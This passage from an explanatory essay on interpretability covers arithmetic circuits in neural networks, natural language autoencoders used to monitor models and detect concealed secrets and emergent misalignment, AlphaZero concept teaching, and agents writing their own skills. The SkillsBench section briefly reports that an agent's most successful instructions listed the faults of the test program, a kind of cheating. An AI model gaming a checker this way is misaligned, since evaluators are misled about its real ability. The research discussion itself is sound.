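| 5 + 8 | 390° = 30° | 1 | 195° | 0.71 | 390° = 30° | 1 |
| 10 + 3 | 390° = 30° | 1 | 15° | 0.26 | 30° | 1 |
| 1 + 7 | 240° | 8 | None | 0 | None | None |

The formulas for the scores show why the answers usually agree:

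- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every candidate answer c, so it shrinks all the scores without changing which is highest. But when two numbers sit directly opposite each other, like 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre, so every answer scores zero.

The Pizza doesn't need to multiply the two numbers' coordinates, because neurons can double an angle approximately using absolute values. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version, which works like this for 10 + 3:

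1. Add the horizontal coordinates: x = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.
2. Add the vertical coordinates: y = −0.866 + 1 = 0.134.
3. Calculate (|x| − |y|) ÷ 2 = 0.183.
4. Calculate (|x + y| − |x − y|) ÷ 2√2 = 0.095.

The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at about 27°. The exact answer is 30°, but the nearest hour is still 1. The trained network used a more complicated version of the same method.

A clock with 59 hours has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still score badly. The network compensated by using several circles, each of which places different pairs nearly opposite each other. When the researchers left it with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three, it got 91.4% right, while the network with ordinary attention got them all right.

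### Telling them apart

Both networks always gave the right answer, so their answers could not show which procedure each one used, just as a good obsidian blade could not show whether the knapper had used a crutch or a hook. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for measurements that should differ between the two procedures.

The researchers first checked how the scores change when each number's position on the circle shifts slightly. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two positions, so moving either number by the same amount has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of moving one number depends on where the other one is. They measured how similar the two effects were, where 100% means the effects always matched in direction. The similarity was 99.37% for the network with fixed attention and 33.36% for the one with ordinary attention.

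They also measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers. In the Pizza, the correct answer scores 0.97 for 0 + 1 but 0.26 for 10 + 3, while in the Clock it scores 1 for both. On a scale where 0 means distance explains all the variation and 1 means it explains none, the fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the other 0.85.

When the researchers isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in its scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza formula, 75% might have looked like decent support for the Clock.

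The two procedures don't account for every network, either. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The cut-off for a clean circle was strict, but some of the networks that missed it arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

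### Two procedures or one?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock occurs in practice. They downloaded Zhong's two networks and examined the inputs to their neurons, grouping the neurons by frequency. A Clock should place every pair of numbers on the rim of a circle, at the position of their sum, while the Pizza, which adds the two numbers' positions, should fill in a disc. They found a disc in both networks.

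They then studied 703 trained networks and found almost no difference, on their measures, between those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention. They also proved that the Clock cannot arise at that stage if the neurons have a certain simple wave form and treat the two numbers alike.

This is a serious challenge to the Clock, since it uses the original networks and many new ones, but it doesn't make Zhong's measurements wrong. Those measurements cover the whole network because they compare the final scores with the positions on the circle, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mostly compare one stage. Two networks could pass their neurons similar information and still process it somewhat differently afterwards.

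Whether two networks count as using the same procedure depends partly on how much detail the description includes. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a more general procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle in a network favours a set of candidate answers, and combining the circles singles out the correct one.

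In French archaeologists' terms for knapping, the Clock and the Pizza would share a method but differ in technique. McCracken and colleagues found support for this in networks with one to four layers. Most of them also worked on the study of the 703 networks, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

Researchers' tools can also make two procedures look more different than they are. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier procedure than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to a method of analysis designed for addition. A better-suited method shows that the network turns multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, so 6 × 5 can be calculated by adding the exponents to get 3⁸. Powers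 of 3 repeat every six steps on this clock, so 3⁸ is the same as 3², which is 2. Multiplying directly gives 30, which also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

### How language models add ordinary numbers

Recovering a procedure from a language model is harder, because the model has many more neurons and uses them for many other tasks. Researchers have proposed two different accounts of how such models do ordinary arithmetic.

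In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. They studied four models doing addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Meta's Llama3-8B, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Within the circuit's middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for good results.

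Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others may respond because the first number is even. Each slightly raises the score of the answers that fit its pattern. No single pattern identifies the correct answer, 158, but 158 gets the highest total score. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

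Nikankin and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and it generally fell less on other sums. The sums the model got wrong had slightly more applicable rules than those it got right, though the researchers had expected them to have too few. The model made these mistakes because the rules gave the correct answer too little support.

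Kantamneni and Tegmark propose something closer to the Clock. In the three models they studied, the spiral that represents a number combines a straight line, which tracks its size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sum 27 + 48 shows how two of the circles could work together:

- On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit takes up 36°. The angles for 27 and 48 are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, the same direction as 180°, so the last digit is 5.
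- On the circle that repeats every 100, each unit takes up 3.6°. The angles are 97.2° and 172.8°, which add up to 270°, so the answer is 75.

The larger circle gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are so close together that a small error could turn 75 into 74. The smaller circle makes that mistake less likely.

To test this, the researchers gave the model GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the ones their spiral predicted for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer about 86% as much as inserting the right number's real activations did. A spiral fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

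Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain why their accounts differ. The accounts partly describe the same thing at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows one of Nikankin's rules, and its response is also a wave that repeats every 10. Either account would fit how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, by combining a rough estimate with the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know how the model combines two spirals into a third, and a bag of heuristics might be how it does so.

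But researchers still disagree about whether the neurons belong to one scheme. If they do, a few waves should predict what each neuron does for every sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for individual neurons preserved only about 75% of the real neurons' performance, so some of the computation may not fit the scheme. Their spiral also worked less well for some other tasks, such as whole-number division, and less well in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Nikankin and colleagues, however, acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise, and people might see separate rules where the model has a single system.

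*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives the wave account some further support. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers isolated 28 neurons that contribute to particular waves when the model answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the month six months after October, the model seems to first do ordinary addition, 10 + 6 = 16, and then convert 16 to April, rather than go round a circle of 12. The researchers studied only this model and don't assume that others work the same way.

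### How many explanations fit?

More than one explanation of a network may pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed *exclusive or* (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round.

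The researchers tried both of the usual ways of finding an explanation:

- *Circuit first.* They removed every possible combination of parts and kept each remaining circuit that still gave perfect answers. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.
- *Procedure first.* They started with two procedures for XOR and looked for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps, including under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, and both procedures had some.

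The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the procedure-first one. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

The huge circuit-first numbers are less alarming than they look, because a circuit only had to produce the right answers by itself. Crabtree set a much stricter standard for his Folsom points. The 159 matches are more worrying because they passed an interventional test and still supported two different procedures. However, some of the 159 differ only in where they locate the same procedure in the network.

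XOR is also a very easy task that leaves much of the network free. When the researchers trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, though it levelled off after about four tasks. In a network larger than the XOR ones that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. A language model must use its neurons for far more tasks, which may rule out many alternative explanations, but it also has far more neurons, and nobody can count all its circuits.

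Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. One that lets people predict and control what a network does may be good enough for many purposes. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to prevent a certain kind of output, but it doesn't establish which procedure the network actually follows. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because in these experiments that criterion didn't narrow the candidates to one.

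They suggest that researchers also account for the parts an explanation leaves out and combine several kinds of evidence. Zhong's work on the Pizza also suggests choosing tests on which the rival explanations disagree.

### Turning a network into a program

All this work takes a lot of human effort, and people tend to find the procedures they already have in mind. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated it for some simple networks with a system called MIPS, which turns a trained network into Python code. They used *recurrent* networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry their activations forward to the next. MIPS works in three stages:

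1. It converts the network's activations into whole numbers.
2. It uses these to describe the network as a *finite state machine*, a set of states with rules for moving from one to another.
3. It searches for short logical or arithmetical formulas that reproduce the rules, and writes them out as a program.

The researchers tried MIPS on 62 tasks that such networks can learn, and it produced a correct program for 32. GPT-4, a language model that can write programs directly, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Today's language models would probably do much better than GPT-4. But only MIPS gives evidence of how the trained network does the task, because it builds its program from the network's states, while a language model writes its own solution.

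A program is easier to check than a description in words, because anyone can run it on new inputs. Extracting one from a large language model would be harder. GPT-J's state at each token in each layer consists of 4,096 numbers, and no small set of whole numbers may capture what they do. Several groups are now trying to describe such states in ordinary English.

### Translating activations into text

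In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced *natural language autoencoders*, according to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026). Each consists of two models trained together. The *verbaliser* receives an activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. The verbaliser gets a greater reward when the result is closer to the original. The idea is that if another model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain most of the activation's information.

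*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the verbaliser as a copy of the model under study that takes the activation as input where a word would normally go. Training was unstable at first, so the developers began by training both models on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. This may explain why the descriptions are readable, but it also makes the verbaliser more likely to summarise the text instead of describing what the model is doing with it.

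A description may identify an activation without explaining it, just as a catalogue number lets a curator find a flake without recording how the knapper struck it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early test by Chalnev, in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev thought this mostly confirmed that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

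*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the descriptions contain information that is missing from a model's answers. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of an old book, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself.

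So the descriptions can be more useful than a direct question. But the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, and it may have worked out the blogger's age from clues in the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that explanations can draw on the verbaliser's own processing in this way. Even if the activation contains the age, the model may not use it.

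The most convincing tests use secrets that the researchers planted. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the objection that a verbaliser might only reconstruct the text the model is reading, without revealing anything about the model. The researchers gave the same text to three versions of one model, each trained to conceal a different word. The verbaliser produced a different answer for each version, though it had not been retrained for any of them. Since the text was identical, the differences must have come from the models.

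*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses natural language autoencoders to describe in words how a model's activations differ before and after such training. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The method was less successful at detecting *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. It detected this better than a method that looked only at the model's outputs, but not better than the best existing ways of comparing models.

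These tests don't show that a verbaliser can recover a procedure, which is much more complex than a secret word. Researchers could test a verbaliser on a procedure they already know something about. For example, if Llama-3.1-8B really gets from October to April by way of 16, a good description of its activations partway through should mention 16. Researchers could then change the activations so that the description mentions 17, and see whether the answer becomes May.

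Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on modular addition, now leads a team with more practical aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team wants to work on measurable tasks related to safety problems in current models. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text looks more achievable. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

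## Testing a model's know-how by teaching it to someone else

A researcher who can't put a model's method into words may still be able to teach it. A learner test checks whether a learner performs better after being taught from an account of the method. The account can be written instructions or just well-chosen examples, and the learner can be a person or another model.

The test measures whether an account is useful, not whether it is true. A child who learned to add from Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation would get the right answers, even though the model itself added differently. A learner's success is therefore good evidence that an account is true only if a false one would probably have failed, and researchers need a comparison group to check this.

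### Finding ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue. The researchers extracted ideas, which they call *concepts*, in three steps:

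1. They picked positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves. Ideas that AlphaZero learned so late were likely to be complex.
2. In each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rated lower, and recorded the network's activations after each move.
3. They searched for a short list of activations that was consistently higher along the preferred line.

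Let z⁺ be the activations after a given move of the preferred line, and z⁻ the activations at the same point in an inferior line. The researchers looked for weights v such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ after every move, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible, which leaves most of them at zero.

Suppose the network had only three activations. Along the preferred line they are (5, 2, 1) and then (6, 1, 3), and along the inferior line they are (3, 2, 4) and then (2, 3, 3). The weights (1, 0, 0) work because the first activation is higher on the preferred line both times. In the real network, one of the layers the researchers used had 16,384 activations. The researchers also searched for weights that gave the preferred line a lower score, because some good plans work by preventing something.

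The search for concepts in AlphaZero produced many candidates, but some applied to only a single position or matched ideas that players already know. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating that concept. They trained the earlier version to match the finished version's move choices on some of those positions and tested it on others.

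Students trained on a concept's examples learned that concept faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the benefit didn't come merely from copying a stronger player. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the first group played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of its ordinary training. But the first group also did better than the second on random positions. They apparently learned some chess in general, and the examples may simply have been good teaching material.

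This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to their rule for choosing the student, so earlier versions of the model may already have used many of the discarded concepts. The others may have been impossible to teach this way.

A second filter checked for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it better. This removed 27.1% of them, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter can show that a concept is unusual in recorded games, but some player may still know it.

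### Four grandmasters

In one of the puzzles, White can move a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats to e3. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and White can later give up the queen and come out ahead. Without that weakness, White would be losing. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle moved the bishop straight to e3.

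All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved about four puzzles for each concept, next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

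| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if they calculated the standard error across the 13 concepts in the usual way, these counts would give at least about 0.3. The gain could still be significant with an error of that size. A cruder test, which considers only whether each score rose or fell, gives weaker evidence of a gain. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time.

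The lack of a control group for the grandmasters is a bigger problem. The student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions, but no grandmaster took the second set of puzzles after studying unrelated lines or no lines at all. The second set may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only to distrust the obvious move. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players already look for hidden ideas. Even so, the first grandmaster saw the answers after getting all twelve puzzles wrong, which is a strong hint to look for something odd.

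Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept, which seems right. If the gains are real, they are a striking case of tacit teaching. The researchers could describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle only loosely, and they admit that it isn't clear what its examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied it had to work it out for himself, like Polanyi's pupil, yet he went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

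But at best, the grandmasters learned to recognise a kind of plan that AlphaZero tends to use. They did not learn its procedure, because they had to find the moves without its search.

### Can a model write its own manual?

Language models can write instructions, so researchers can test more directly whether a model's account of a task helps anyone do it. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents, which are models that do a task by running commands and reading the results. Developers often give agents *skills*, which are folders of written instructions that sometimes include short programs. The benchmark has 87 tasks, such as analysing financial filings or scheduling a factory, and a program checks each result.

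People had written the main set of skills, which could explain how to do a type of task but couldn't contain the answer to the test task. Across 18 combinations of model and software, these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. The skill named the statistical distribution that US government hydrologists use, and success rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

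The researchers then had three of the agents write their own skills. One session of the model wrote the instructions, and a fresh session had to do the task with them.

| Model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

*SkillsBench*'s first results, from early 2026, could be read as showing that models can do things they can't explain. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills for AI models, models in those results scored 1.3 percentage points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills at all. The survey suggested that models can't yet reliably write the procedures they benefit from reading.

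But when Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs, they found other reasons for the poor results:

- Many agents never opened the instructions. In 10 of 12 runs examined with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, there was no sign that the agent had noticed them.
- Writing sometimes got in the way of the work. With Claude, both sessions shared one run, and in one case the writing used it up before the second session had produced anything.
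- Some instructions were confidently wrong. One skill insisted that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agents that followed it got an object's mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The researchers later changed that test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so even this example is debatable.
- The clearest success was a kind of cheating, because the instructions listed the specific faults in the test program.

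The prompt also told the writers not to solve the task, like a knapper who must write a manual without striking a flake. In one case, the writer had already produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder, as the prompt required. So the experiment mainly shows that instructions written in advance can be useless or harmful. It provides little evidence about whether a model can explain how it succeeded.

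These learner tests also depend on whether the learner reads the account. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that even human-written skills helped much less when agents had to decide whether to load them or had to pick them out from irrelevant ones.

### Writing after the work

Newer experiments suggest that models write much better instructions once they have seen how the work goes. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, ran GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the *SkillsBench* tasks, and it succeeded 56.4% of the time with human-written skills.

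They then let an agent built on the same model study records of earlier attempts, work out what had gone wrong and revise the instructions, up to four times per skill. A separate reviewer rejected changes that made no real difference or that the working agent never used. These skills reached 60.7%, 4.3 percentage points above the human ones. On 83 tasks, that is a difference of three or four tasks, so the two are best treated as about equal. That is still a good result, because the agent started from a template with no guidance for the particular task. SkillEvolver, an earlier method that revises skills over only two rounds, reached 54.5%.

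In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared skills written before any attempt with skills revised after failures, using three other models and 207 tasks. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

| Model | No skills | Skills written beforehand | Skills revised after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 134 |

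Some of the improvement could be luck, because each failed task got up to five more attempts and counted as solved at the first success. With GPT-5.5, the method solved 53 of 117 failed tasks, or 45%. If each new attempt had an 11% chance of success regardless of the instructions, five attempts would solve about 44%. But two other revision methods, also limited to five rounds, solved only 34 and 33 tasks, so luck can't easily explain the whole improvement. Tan and colleagues also reran the finished skills, which is a fairer test than counting the first success.

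The instructions may also be narrow. The researchers wanted each skill for repeated use on a single task, so they revised and tested it on that task. The skill might contain little more than the corrections that task needed. They would have to try it on new tasks to show that it captures a method.

The paper's way of diagnosing failures could improve learner tests in general. A second model reads the record of each run without being told whether the run succeeded, and labels each instruction by whether the agent followed it, ignored it, or never met the situation it was for. In the paper's example, an agent must report a total in US dollars. Because all the orders are in euros, it leaves them unconverted and fails. The instruction was correct, so the revision keeps it and adds that the agent must convert even when every order is in the same currency.

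Teachers of knapping could use the same distinction to tell bad advice from good advice that a pupil can't yet carry out. Putt's beginners may have been given good advice they weren't ready to follow. When Tan and colleagues removed the labels, their method corrected about a fifth fewer failures in one test with GPT-5.5.

Given these results, a model writing instructions seems more like an archaeologist studying Ishi's waste flakes than like Ishi explaining his craft. The revised instructions came from records of runs, which another model could have read equally well. To test whether a model has any inside knowledge of how it succeeds, researchers could choose tasks it solves reliably and ask it to describe its method afterwards. A different model would write instructions from the same records. If both sets helped learners equally on new tasks, the first model's instructions would not have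 benefited from any inside knowledge.

### What the experts left out

A model can also try to write down a human skill. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics tutoring, using an existing collection of online conversations with children in the first five grades. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

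Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their reasoning into three steps. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both replies, and asked it to work out how the experts think. They also had it write guidance without seeing any conversations, and guidance based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. Each person read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. The table shows how far the novices' average fell below the experts'.

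| Guidance | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, in any form | −0.09 |

Novices with the last kind of guidance scored about as well as the experts, and significantly better than those given the experts' own account. GPT-4o's guidance without the conversations did no better than the experts' account, so its general knowledge can't explain this result. Something in the conversations helped, at least when the model could choose its own format.

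Most of the advantage was in tone, however. The caring score accounted for about four-fifths of it, and the two kinds of guidance did not differ significantly in usefulness. Tutors following GPT-4o's version were to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement. In the experts' version, encouragement was one of ten options under a more general step, so a novice could easily skip it. Encouragement had therefore come up in the interviews, and the model mainly made it more prominent. In Collins's terms, this looks more like relational knowledge than something the experts were unable to say.

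Another weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and judged the results, so it may have scored replies higher for following its own advice. In a related test, it also wrote the replies, and it rated those based on its best guidance 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies. For comparison, the researchers had eight experienced tutors rate 40 replies. The researchers also report similar results with other language models, but they did not measure whether the children learned more.

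Even with better scoring, the trial could only show that the guidance improves novices' replies. It couldn't show whether the guidance describes how the experts decide, because an expert may encourage a child without following any rule about encouragement. To test that, researchers could ask people to predict an expert's reply to a new mistake, with and without the guidance, as Mayne and colleagues did with models' explanations.

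### Learning from numbers about cats

Sometimes a learner picks up a trait from material that doesn't describe it at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) that gave *subliminal learning* its name:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats.
2. They have it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The lists never mention cats.
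3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on these lists.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal. Sometimes it now answers "cat", or even "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The student has acquired the teacher's preference, but a person who studied the same lists would learn nothing about cats. If researchers had been testing whether the lists were a good account of the teacher's preferences, the student would have passed. Its success shows that the training carried some information from one model to the other, but not that the lists explained anything or that the student could explain what it had learned to someone else.

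Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open-weight model. Other researchers found it in another open-weight model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by training a small add-on instead of the whole network. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes its models for customers, so outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models. Even if the effect is limited to one training method, it shows that a student model can succeed for reasons nobody would find by reading the lesson.

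This matters for the AlphaZero study, where the student was an earlier version of its teacher and learned by matching the teacher's preferences among moves. It could also have picked up habits unrelated to the concept, and its improvement on random positions suggests that it did learn more than the concept. The grandmasters are better evidence because they had only the positions and the lines of play, and had to use them as a human player would.

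The agents in *SkillsBench* read their instructions and were not fine-tuned on them, so subliminal learning as Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it doesn't apply to them. But one copy of a model may still find another copy's instructions clearer than anyone else would, because the two share the same assumptions. Testing the instructions on a different model, or on people, would reduce the chance that they work only because of those shared assumptions.

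### Understanding a proof without learning to find one

Mathematicians have recently had to learn from AI models under less artificial conditions. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether any assignment of values to n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis the time must still grow like 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero.

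The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the model's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). As n grows, √log n grows without limit, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0, and the hypothesis is false.

A researcher who studied the algorithm and then found a simpler proof would clearly have understood the result, since someone who had only memorised a proof would struggle to simplify it. This would be a harder test than the one the grandmasters faced, because they only had to choose the right move.

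But the researcher would have learned only why the hypothesis is false. The model also had to find the algorithm when nobody knew one existed. Anyone who now studies the algorithm knows what to look for and has a working example, much as Crabtree had Folsom points to copy. A simpler proof may also leave out the ideas that led the model to its own.

A finished proof usually leaves out the failed attempts, just as a finished stone point has lost most of the marks of its early shaping. If OpenAI kept a record of the model's search, that record would be more like the waste flakes, which preserve more of the earlier steps. Researchers could use records of several searches in a learner test of the skill itself. One group of mathematicians would study the records, another would study only the finished proofs, and both would then work on open problems. If the first group solved more of them, it would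 have learned something about how the model finds proofs.
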